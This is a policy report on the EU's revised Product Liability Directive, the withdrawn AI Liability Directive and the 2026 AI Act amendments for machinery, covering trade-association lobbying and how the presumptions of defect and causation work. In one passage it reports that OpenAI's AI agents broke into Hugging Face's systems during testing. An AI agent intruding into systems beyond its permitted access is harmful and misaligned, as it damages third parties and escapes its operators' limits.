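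The definition of damage also changed somewhat against the associations' interests during the negotiations. The proposal defined damage as material losses only. The final text adds compensation for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, if national law allows it and the losses result from an injury or other damage that the directive covers. Psychological harm needs medical recognition and certification. Discrimination and privacy infringements are not grounds for a claim on their own.

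### How the presumptions work

Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. It may also have to compile new documents from its records. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets, for example by blacking out passages or restricting who can attend hearings. The May 2023 statement warned of a culture of "discovery", the American practice in which each side can demand large volumes of the other's documents. The final text does not go that far, and a recital tells courts to prevent unfocused searches. Defendants also gained a right to request evidence from claimants.

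Article 10 keeps the 1985 rule that the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but it adds five rebuttable presumptions:

| Article | What the court must find | What it then presumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
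| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| 10(3) | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose the warehouse worker with the broken leg sues the robot maker. An accident report and a colleague's account make the claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to disclose the robot's logs and test results. If the maker withholds them, the court presumes a defect. The worker still needs to establish that the defect caused the injury. Article 10(3) may provide a presumption of causation, because a collision is the typical result when a robot fails to detect people.

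A breach of safety law also leads to a presumption of defect. Leaving out a recording function that the law requires counts as such a breach. The Expert Group had proposed a broader version of this rule. ITI had complained that many AI developers do not log their models' inputs and outputs. The directive does not itself require logging, but some other laws do. The obvious malfunction rule covers cases such as a glass bottle that explodes in someone's hand.

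Article 10(4) matters most for AI. Suppose the maker discloses everything, but the robot's recognition software is a neural network that the worker's expert cannot interpret. The worker must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but need not prove this or explain how the AI system works. The worker must also show that a defect is likely, perhaps with reports that the same model missed crouching people in other warehouses. If the court agrees, the maker has to prove that the robot was safe enough, for example with tests on kneeling people. The maker can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult.

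The presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. The directive does not define "likely". Many national courts require a high degree of probability before they accept a fact, and the presumption lowers that standard considerably. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so the change may be small.

The rules on who is liable may help an Irish claimant more. In the earlier example, the robot's hardware had a 40% chance of having caused the accident and the recognition software 35%. The robot maker is liable for its own work and for any defective component it built in, so the worker can add the two figures in a claim against the maker and reach 75%. The worker can also sue the software developer, and companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it.

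EuroCommerce and its co-signatories called the proposed presumptions a reversal of the burden of proof that would make defendants "prove a negative". This fairly describes a company's position once a court has applied Article 10(4), but it is wrong about the system as a whole, because a claimant who can show only an injury still loses. According to the recitals, the lawmakers wanted to avoid a reversal.

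BEUC wanted the burden of proof reversed, especially for complex products. It argued that disclosure would not help consumers who lacked the expertise to interpret technical data, and that companies would invoke trade secrets to avoid it. Article 10(4) partly addresses these concerns, since it applies when disclosure has not been enough. But the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely, and may have to pay an expert to do it.

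The Commission had considered reversing the burden of proof in its impact assessment but proposed presumptions instead, so the associations had already avoided their worst outcome by September 2022. They did not get better terms afterwards. ITI asked lawmakers to restrict the complexity rule to cases where proof was "objectively impossible", but they widened it slightly instead. Under the proposal, the difficulty of proof had to result from technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant had to show that the product had contributed to the damage. The final text treats complexity as only the main example of a reason for the difficulty and drops the separate requirement to show contribution.

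The presumptions do not necessarily help companies that sue each other. If the robot maker compensates the worker and then tries to recover the money from the software developer, the maker could face a stricter standard of proof than the worker did, the European Law Institute warned. It proposed similar evidence rules for both stages, but lawmakers left the matter to national law. They did allow a manufacturer to agree by contract not to recover the money from a small software firm whose software it uses.

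### Marketplaces, open source and undiscoverable defects

Under Article 8, an online platform that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor is liable in the same way as any other company in that role. A platform that only connects traders with consumers is liable if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or a trader under its control, was the seller. It can still avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

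The directive also makes the foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable, as the August 2022 letter had suggested. BEUC had objected to relying on these representatives, because a manufacturer can end their mandate at any time and need not give them money for compensation. It wanted platforms to pay whenever a producer outside the EU did nothing to remedy the harm. Lawmakers did not accept this, but they made companies that store and ship goods liable where there is no importer or representative in the EU. A marketplace that runs its own warehouses may therefore be liable for what it ships.

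ITI had asked lawmakers to move the open-source exclusion from a recital into an article, and they did. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. ITI also wanted the exclusion to cover all open-source software, but it does not. Supplying software for money counts as commercial, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A robot maker that builds a volunteer's free code into its machine is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer is not.

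Article 11 keeps the development risk defence. Industry wanted it unchanged, and EFPIA argued that without it producers would pay for factors beyond their control. BEUC considered the defence incompatible with digital products that their makers can monitor and change after the sale. The final version takes some account of BEUC's objection. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, rather than what the company knew, and it can cover the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A robot maker that still supplies updates could not rely only on what scientists knew on the day of sale.

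The Commission had proposed ending the national opt-out, which would have guaranteed producers the defence in every country, but Article 18 restored the opt-out. Countries can keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve a public interest such as health or security. A government proposing a new exception must wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A country could use this procedure to remove the defence for learning AI systems, a change that 44 respondents had supported in the consultation.

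### Germany and the deadline

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Article 3 forbids them to be stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it, so lobbying national governments can change much less than lobbying in Brussels could. The recitals leave some questions about evidence to each country, including how specific a request for evidence must be and what the penalties are for refusing it.

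German business concentrated on the disclosure rules. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, responded to the justice ministry's draft in *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (DIHK, 2025). It argued that the rules contradicted basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. It also asked for better protection of trade secrets and opposed any widening of the law's scope.

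Five months later, DIHK repeated the objection to disclosure almost word for word in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (DIHK, 2026), its response to the government's bill. It argued in its written statement for the Bundestag's hearing on 13 April 2026 that the bill went further than the directive required and urgently needed correction. The medical technology association BVMed (2026) was more worried about mass claims and litigation funding, which the May 2023 statement had failed to curb at EU level.

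The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026, and Germany promulgated it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry took comments on its draft until 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. An injured person generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company, so Austrian claimants may have to use the old law for some time after the deadline.

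Even in Germany, the old rules will apply for years, because the new ones cover only products put on the market from the deadline onwards. A robot delivered in 2025 stays under the 1985 regime, with its €500 threshold and without the new presumptions, unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

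## The EU AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive (AILD) to make it easier to bring claims under national fault-based rules when an AI system was involved. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), proposed the same day, does not cover claims by businesses or claims against a deployer who carelessly used a product that was not defective, so these still depend on national rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AILD proposal. Neither Parliament nor the Council had yet agreed on a position.

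### From strict liability to a lighter design

The Commission's advisers and Parliament had both asked for stronger rules. In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for the operators of technologies that work in public places and can typically cause serious harm. The operator is whoever controls the system's risk and benefits from its use, which is often the deployer but can be a developer that keeps running the system remotely. The experts did not want strict liability for stationary robots that work on closed premises and endanger few people. The rule would therefore have helped a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot more than a factory worker injured by a stationary one.

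Parliament asked for a similar rule on 20 October 2020, in a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German centre-right member. It wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and a reversed burden of proof on fault for other AI.

In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission set the goal of giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. A general reversal of the burden of proof would have gone further, because someone injured by an AI system would have had an easier claim than someone injured by an ordinary machine.

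The 2022 proposal therefore kept fault-based liability but made claims easier to prove in two ways. Under Article 3, anyone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask a court to order the developer or deployer to disclose evidence about it, even before suing. They needed enough facts to make a claim plausible. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

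Article 4 added a rebuttable presumption of a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant first had to show that the defendant was at fault, for example by breaking a duty in the AI Act meant to prevent this kind of damage. The claimant also had to show that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output and that the output had caused the damage. Article 5 left strict liability to a later review.

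The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability illustrates the difference with an example. A company runs a fleet of street-cleaning robots, supervised remotely by one employee. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner and hits the pushchair, injuring the baby. The vision software may have failed, the developer may not have supplied an update, the cleaning company may not have installed it, the supervisor may have missed a warning, or someone may have attacked the sensors.

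If the parents discovered that the cleaning company had ignored an update, the AILD would require them to show that this was careless and reasonably likely to have affected the robot's vision. The company would then have to prove that its carelessness did not lead to the collision. Under strict liability, the parents would only have to show that the company's robot hit the pushchair. The AILD was also narrower than the PLD, whose presumptions can cover the defect itself, because the AILD would have presumed fault only against a defendant that withheld evidence.

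The presumption would not have mattered where AI only advises a person who then decides, such as a doctor using diagnostic software, because the victim can sue over the doctor's decision in the usual way. Medical technology companies had argued that health professionals should be responsible for such decisions, and the Commission recorded that the companies' feedback confirmed its analysis.

### What businesses told the Commission

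The Commission's consultation on the PLD had a separate part on AI, which drew 233 replies, including 63 from business associations and 29 from companies. The table combines the answers of these two groups and leaves out those that were neutral or gave no opinion.

| Statement or measure | Agreed | Disagreed | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With opaque AI, victims can find it hard to prove their claims | 35 | 24 | 85 |
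| With autonomous AI, it can be hard to link damage to a person's conduct | 30 | 38 | 85 |
| It is uncertain how national liability rules apply to AI | 27 | 44 | 85 |
| Defendants should have to disclose technical information | 28 | 27 | 86 |
| Courts should hold a refusal to disclose against the defendant | 19 | 54 | 86 |
| Courts should presume causation if a developer broke its safety duties | 26 | 36 | 86 |
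| Defendants should bear the burden of proof on how an opaque system works | 21 | 54 | 86 |
| The EU should set uniform strict liability for certain AI | 28 | 35 | 84 |
| The EU should set minimum strict liability that countries can exceed | 12 | 59 | 84 |

More businesses agreed than disagreed that victims can struggle to prove a claim against an opaque system, but most opposed the stronger remedies. The last two rows suggest that many of them worried more about having 27 different national regimes than about strict liability. On another question, 46 of 85 expected at least some extra costs if countries adapted their rules in different ways, and 13 expected none.

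When businesses ranked eight policy options, 51% gave first place to an option that included EU rules on AI liability beyond the PLD, 17% preferred to rely on the PLD alone, and 32% wanted no EU action. Six of the eight options included such additional rules, so the design of the question favoured them, and the 51% may overstate support for something like the AILD.

Some of the figures are unusable because the Commission's report contradicts itself. It states twice that 45 of 85 businesses agreed that victims of AI may be less protected than other victims, and once that 45 disagreed. Two passages show businesses favouring, by 30 to 25, a presumption of causation against deployers who break their duties, and a third shows them opposing it by the same margin.

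### Whether the answers shaped the proposal

The Commission gave business opposition as one of its reasons for not reversing the burden of proof, citing the 54 of 86 businesses that disagreed with the idea. The same number had opposed holding a refusal to disclose against the defendant, but the Commission proposed that anyway.

The Commission had other reasons to reject a reversal of the burden of proof. National systems rest on the principle that claimants prove their case, and it doubted that governments would give this up. It also wrote that companies' interest in preserving gaps in compensation "should not define public policy".

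On strict liability, the Commission cited the opposition of "a clear majority" of businesses. A majority, 59 of 84, did oppose minimum rules that countries could exceed, but only 35 opposed uniform rules. The associations' position papers, however, were almost all against both. The Commission also argued for waiting because the riskiest systems were mostly not yet on the market, insurers lacked data on accidents, and easier proof might be enough. Parliament had requested strict liability and business disliked it, and the review clause postponed the decision.

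The Commission had sent a draft of the assessment in March 2022 to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments. The Board's opinion, *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence*, was positive "with reservations". The Board asked the Commission to explain the opposition from business, to separate the views of producers from those of users if possible, and to show whether it had taken them into account. It did not treat the opposition as a reason to stop.

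The Board was more critical of the economic case. The Commission estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly through greater legal certainty. It also estimated that insurance premiums would rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year and that defendants would have to advance €200 to €1,600 per case. The Board objected that the supporting study had not modelled these options, and that the claim of a net benefit for business appeared to contradict businesses' own views.

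In its reply, the Commission suggested that companies had answered as future defendants, overlooking that they could also be victims. It added that many probably expected to avoid paying under existing law because victims could not prove otherwise justified claims. The respondents did not state these motives, which are the Commission's guess.

The Board had also complained that the draft did not explain why it ignored Parliament's call to reverse the burden of proof. The Commission then expanded that passage, drawing on the consultation, so part of the stated reasoning may have come after the decision. But the consultation had closed in January, and officials already knew businesses' views when they submitted the draft.

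### Small firms and Eurochambres

Business respondents were divided, and associations of small and medium-sized firms confirmed the problems more often than the others did. Seven of these associations expected differences between national rules to raise companies' costs, and one did not. Four supported EU action to ease the victim's burden of proof, and three opposed it. Only nine individual small firms replied. All of them wanted EU action, and almost all approved of strict liability.

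Such small numbers are weak evidence on their own, but a larger consultation in 2020 had a similar result. In it, 60% of small and medium-sized firms wanted to adapt national liability rules to AI, compared with 45% of companies overall. At a Commission webinar that June, an organisation speaking mainly for small firms asked for a reversed burden of proof, so that companies harmed by AI would benefit as well as consumers. An organisation representing start-ups was more wary, warning that strict liability for high-risk AI could stifle innovation.

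Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, made the fullest business case for a separate law. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), it pointed out that the easier rules of proof would be available to businesses as well as consumers, whereas only natural persons can claim under the PLD. Eurochambres therefore thought it made sense to have two laws. A wholesaler whose stock a robot had crushed could have used the AILD but not the PLD. Eurochambres also expected common rules to help developers by reducing the risk that each country would write its own. It even approved of the clause under which the Commission would later reconsider stricter liability.

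Eurochambres objected strongly to the details of the proposal but did not ask the Commission to drop it. Most European legal systems have no procedure for demanding evidence before a lawsuit, and Eurochambres feared abusive requests from anyone "considering" a claim. It asked lawmakers to consider limiting disclosure orders to the actual defendant, to protect security information as well as trade secrets, and to define when a company has refused a request. It also argued that the presumption of causation blurred the distinction many countries draw between unlawful conduct and fault, which might make liability much stricter than intended. It doubted that the EU's power to regulate the single market extended this far.

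### The campaign for withdrawal

Parliament suspended work on the AILD until it had adopted the AI Act, from which the proposal borrowed its definitions. The Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the file, Parliament's research service published a study in September that recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability. National governments' comments appeared in October.

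Industry had begun to oppose the AILD. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (5 November 2024), director-general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl called it "simply not needed", because the Product Liability Directive now covered software. She said there had been no examples where extra legislation was needed. The Commission had acknowledged in 2022 that there were no court cases yet because the most troublesome systems were mostly not on sale, so the lack of examples was weak evidence. She also supported the "many member states" that were questioning the proposal.

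On 29 January 2025, twelve associations called for the AILD's withdrawal in *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They included CCIA, ITI, BSA, AmCham EU, Orgalim, EFPIA and two national business groups, the Polish ZPP and the Czech SPCR. The associations wanted governments to apply and test the new PLD before anyone added to it. They listed several other laws that already applied to AI, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and warned that the AILD could disrupt contracts in which companies divide liability along a supply chain.

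CCIA, ITI and ZPP had lobbied in August 2022 to keep standalone software out of the PLD. After losing, they cited its inclusion as a reason not to adopt a second law. That was a fair argument under the existing law, but the PLD does not cover claims by businesses, claims over careless use, or discrimination. The associations answered that national liability rules already covered AI. The AILD was supposed to settle whether victims could prove their claims under those rules.

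Their evidence that there was no gap was thin. They wrote that Parliament's research service, in its first appraisal of the impact assessment, had "confirmed" the absence of evidence for one. But by their own account, the appraisal criticised a lack of clarity about how the AILD would interact with other initiatives such as the PLD. They did not mention the service's September 2024 study, which recommended that the AILD cover more.

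Voss was meanwhile preparing Parliament's position. The legal affairs committee held a hearing on 30 January. Kroet reported in *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules* that Voss opened a consultation in early February on whether AI posed legal challenges that existing rules missed and whether liability rules harmed innovation. Voss planned a draft report for 4 June and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

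On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AILD for withdrawal, with the explanation "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission would consider whether to table another proposal or try a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič presented the list as an invitation to debate. He said the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council promised to do extensive work on it, according to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

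Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* describes a split in the internal market committee over the AILD on 18 February 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative writing the committee's opinion, had rejected the whole text before the Commission announced its planned withdrawal. In May, the committee called the AILD premature and unnecessary and urged the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. The legal affairs committee voted by an overwhelming majority not to challenge the withdrawal, with the centre-right solidly opposed to a challenge, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

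### Why the Commission gave up

Voss told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that the "sudden U-turn" probably came from industry lobbyists who saw any liability rule as a threat to their business, and that the Commission had "caved". The timing is consistent with this, since the announcement came thirteen days after the twelve associations had asked for it. But the January statement can hardly have been decisive by itself, because a work programme covers the whole Commission and takes longer than that to prepare. Earlier lobbying could have been decisive, but Voss cited no meeting or document. His account also omits the opposition he faced in Parliament from members of his own political family.

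The Commission blamed deadlock for the withdrawal. Šefčovič spoke of proposals that had been stuck for years, but this is a poor description of the AILD. Parliament had spent most of the time waiting for the AI Act, and work had resumed only seven months before the announcement. Voss had a timetable, and Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings until June 2025, was interested in continuing.

The claim that governments had little enthusiasm for the AILD has better support. Authorities from only five countries answered the 2022 consultation, and most governments took no position at a later workshop. DIGITALEUROPE mentioned sceptical governments three months before the withdrawal. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council".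 DIGITALEUROPE and Síkela both had an interest in saying so, but their accounts agree.

The votes in Parliament are the strongest evidence that the AILD would have struggled even without industry lobbying. They show that the Commission was not overriding a Parliament determined to save the proposal. Lobbying may still have influenced the votes, because associations also lobby members of Parliament.

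None of this explains why the Commission updated the text in July 2024 but abandoned it in February 2025. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. The associations cited it as showing that companies needed a "clear, agile and streamlined" legal framework for AI. A new Commission took office in December with simplification as a priority, and it presented the February work programme as a way to cut administrative burdens. The proposal was also easy to give up because few governments defended it. The associations supplied arguments for withdrawal and publicly requested it, but the Commission already had reasons to withdraw the proposal.

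Some critics suspected American pressure. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, held the same week as the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules as a barrier to innovation, IAPP reported. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said there that "we have to cut red tape". Vance's speech came too late to have put the AILD on the list. Pressure could have come earlier through diplomats or through American companies, which AmCham EU and several of the other signatories represent, but there is no public evidence that it changed this decision. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, repeated the accusation in October 2026, telling the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

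She was speaking in a renewed debate over liability rules. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Socialists and Greens wanted the Commission to bring back liability rules, and van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. The PLD would be of little use after such an incident, because the victim is a company and a system still being tested may not be a product on the market.

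Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had taken the same view at a summit in Dublin, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, objected that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

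## The EU AI Act and the exemption for machinery

The AI Act does not provide compensation for injuries, but a breach can help an injured person win a claim by triggering the Product Liability Directive's presumption of defect. The law firm Reed Smith describes this as a "direct bridge" between regulatory compliance and product liability. Trade associations therefore had reason to care about both the cost of complying and the lawsuits that could follow a breach, though in public they argued mostly about the cost.

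### Who must do what

An AI system can be "high-risk" under the act because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an officially approved testing company, called a notified body, to check the product before sale.

The provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, has most of the duties. It must assess and reduce risks, train and test the system on representative data, document the design, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and, if they are employers, tell workers before using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments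 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text with the latest changes marked.

A company that sells a robot under its own name counts as the provider of the robot's safety software, even if it bought the software from someone else. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an online guide to this part of the act, a deployer can also become the provider by rebranding a system, substantially modifying it or giving it a new, high-risk purpose.

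Proof of a breach is of little use to an injured person unless the broken rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. Proving that an entry is missing from a public database does nothing for a worker with a broken leg, but proving that the maker never tested the robot on kneeling people may help a lot. If a deployer ignores its duties, the victim must still bring a fault-based claim under national law.

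### What industry asked for before 2024

In December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, four robotics organizations warned that it would do "severe damage" to small businesses and innovation, Robotics and Automation News reported. They were the IFR, VDMA's robotics association, EUnited Robotics and REInvest Robotics, a company led by Esben Østergaard, who founded the robot maker Universal Robots. Patrick Schwarzkopf ran VDMA's robotics association and was also a director of EUnited, so the four were not fully independent of one another.

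They objected mainly to mandatory outside certification. They wanted manufacturers to declare their own products compliant under both the AI Act and the machinery law, which the EU was revising at the same time. They also wanted to limit the AI Act to "essential human rights risks", which would have left physical injuries to machinery law. Østergaard thought the existing machinery directive was good enough and that the problem was poor enforcement. The four bodies did not discuss how to divide duties between a robot maker and its software supplier.

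In EuroCommerce's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (February 2023), fourteen organisations asked the European Parliament to allocate responsibilities "properly along the value chain" and to leave companies free to allocate them by contract. The organisations included BusinessEurope, BSA, ITI, Insurance Europe, the carmakers' association ACEA and the machine tool makers' association CECIMO.

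The statement did not explain what "properly" meant. BSA's members sell software, CECIMO's build it into machines and EuroCommerce's use those machines in shops and warehouses. Each group would be better off if the duties fell on another, so a more specific request would probably have divided them. They could all support contractual freedom, though it mostly helps whichever company has more bargaining power, and a small robot maker is unlikely to dictate terms to a large AI developer.

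By autumn 2023, lawmakers were also negotiating rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different products. In a joint letter published in November, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) argued that companies should share information, cooperate, and again divide the responsibilities among themselves. It opposed a special category of "high-impact" models on the grounds that nobody could measure high impact.

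| Request | AI Act of 2024 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover only human rights risks (2021) | Covers safety components of products too | Lost |
| Let manufacturers certify themselves (2021) | Depends on each product's own safety law | Partly won |
| Allocate duties by contract (2023) | Contracts settle what suppliers provide, but the act decides who is the provider | Partly won |
| List only truly high-risk uses (2023) | Exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk | Partly won |
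| Follow the OECD's definition of AI (2023) | Very close to it | Won |
| Avoid overlap with existing law (2023) | Both sets of rules apply to machinery, with one combined assessment | Mostly lost |
| No category of high-impact models (2023) | Extra duties for models with "high-impact capabilities" | Lost |

The robotics bodies did better on certification in the machinery law than in the AI Act. The trade union federation industriAll Europe complains that negotiations on the 2023 Machinery Regulation cut the categories of machinery that need an outside check from 25 to six. However, two of the six cover safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, so some of the robots the robotics bodies were most worried about still need an outside check.

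Lawmakers responded to the objection about measurement by presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Computing power is a rough proxy for what a model can do, which partly supports the associations' objection, but it is easy to measure. All developers of general-purpose models must also give the companies that build on them information about the model's abilities and limits, although open-source developers are largely exempt. This is close to the information sharing that industry had proposed. It may help victims indirectly, because a court can order a robot maker to disclose what the developer sent it.

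Article 25 requires other suppliers to have a written agreement with the provider on information, technical access and assistance. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the research centre CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the act. In 2026 lawmakers made some of these duties stricter. If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now disclose its known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. Suppliers that break these duties can be fined.

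### The campaign against "double regulation"

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, which included machinery, medical devices, toys and radio equipment, the act applied in full alongside the product's own law. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the act applies directly. Lawmakers instead have to write its requirements into the product's own law when they update that law.

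In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE asked in June for all these products to get the Section B treatment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act. The bill would mainly postpone the high-risk rules, because the technical standards companies needed were late, and it did not include the change DIGITALEUROPE wanted. In December the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate reform. DIGITALEUROPE cited this in February as a reason to do the same for machinery and radio equipment, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026).

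In March, 48 associations signed a joint statement arguing that manufacturers faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation". According to CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, or €600,000 with certification and staff, plus up to €150,000 a year.

These figures are probably too high for a typical machine builder. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, attributes the €319,000 to the Commission but also gives the Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per product for companies that can use their existing risk management. ZVEI believed the true costs were higher. Still, machine builders already have to assess risks under machinery law, so many of them should be nearer the lower range.

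The associations also overstated how separate the two procedures were. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) claims that manufacturers must run two assessments that "cannot be merged into one", but later acknowledges that Article 43 of the AI Act puts both into a single assessment by a single notified body. It argues more convincingly that this doesn't work in practice because few notified bodies have the necessary approval. Only about 20 of the 44 that check medical devices planned to apply for it. Without finished AI standards, manufacturers that could normally certify themselves would also need an outside check. Some definitions also conflict. The AI Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical device law accepts a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it.

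Most of this evidence concerned medical devices. For machinery, the associations relied more on the general argument that strict rules already covered machine safety, including the use of AI. This argument has some merit. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the certification industry, found AI-specific requirements in only one of the twelve laws in Section A. That law was probably the Machinery Regulation, which covers self-evolving control systems. The case for leaving AI rules to the sector's own law was stronger for machinery than for toys.

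Some opponents also had a financial interest. Certification companies warned that moving products to Section B would create a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years, and DIGITALEUROPE replied that the existing rules guaranteed those companies a stream of paid assessments. But 32 civil society organisations with no such business, including BEUC and associations of doctors and hospitals, gave a similar warning on 7 April.

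### From Parliament's vote to the deal

Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move every law in Section A to Section B. National governments had not asked for this. DIGITALEUROPE reported in April that economy ministries in six countries were open to the move or to similar changes, but the Council then rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026).

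Germany was the important exception. On 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at the Hanover industrial fair that he would push to exempt industrial AI from EU rules where possible, Reuters (2026) reported. VDMA said his call came "at exactly the right time". Large manufacturers, including Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, had also called for the exemption, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*.

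The Cypriot presidency of the Council offered a compromise that left machinery in Section A but would let the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements where machinery law had similar ones. In a position paper, VDMA insisted that at least the Machinery Regulation had to move out of Section A. If lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA recommended keeping the original provisions, because a "halfway solution" might create even more confusion.

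This was a strange position for VDMA, which had spent months calling the original provisions an unbearable burden. It may have been a negotiating tactic, since an association that claims it can do without a deal is harder to satisfy with a weak one. VDMA may also have meant it, because companies had already started preparing for the AI Act and the compromise would have left them waiting for the Commission to decide which parts still applied.

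Talks broke down on 29 April. Negotiators reached an agreement in the early hours of 7 May, under pressure from the original deadline of 2 August for other high-risk systems. Machinery would move to Section B, and everything else would stay in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called this "a major win" for manufacturers and linked it to the joint letter. It said a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. That contradicts DIGITALEUROPE's April argument that all the high-risk obligations would remain and only the procedure would change. A firm that still has to test its data, build in logging and document its design saves only the cost of a second procedure.

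Medical devices stayed in Section A, even though the Commission had proposed moving them but not machinery. The associations had also gathered better evidence for moving medical devices. The most likely explanation is political, since Merz and the large manufacturers had campaigned for industrial AI, while doctors, hospitals and consumer groups had opposed exempting medical devices. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) notes that negotiators also considered exempting toys.

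The remaining products got a version of the compromise that VDMA had disliked. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where a product's own law gives equal or better protection. CCIA called the deal a "missed opportunity" and the postponed deadlines the "bare minimum", according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

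### What moving to Section B does

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, makes the change in four steps:

1. It deletes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
2. As a result, only a few AI Act provisions still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, mainly the test for what counts as high-risk and a rule on real-world trials.
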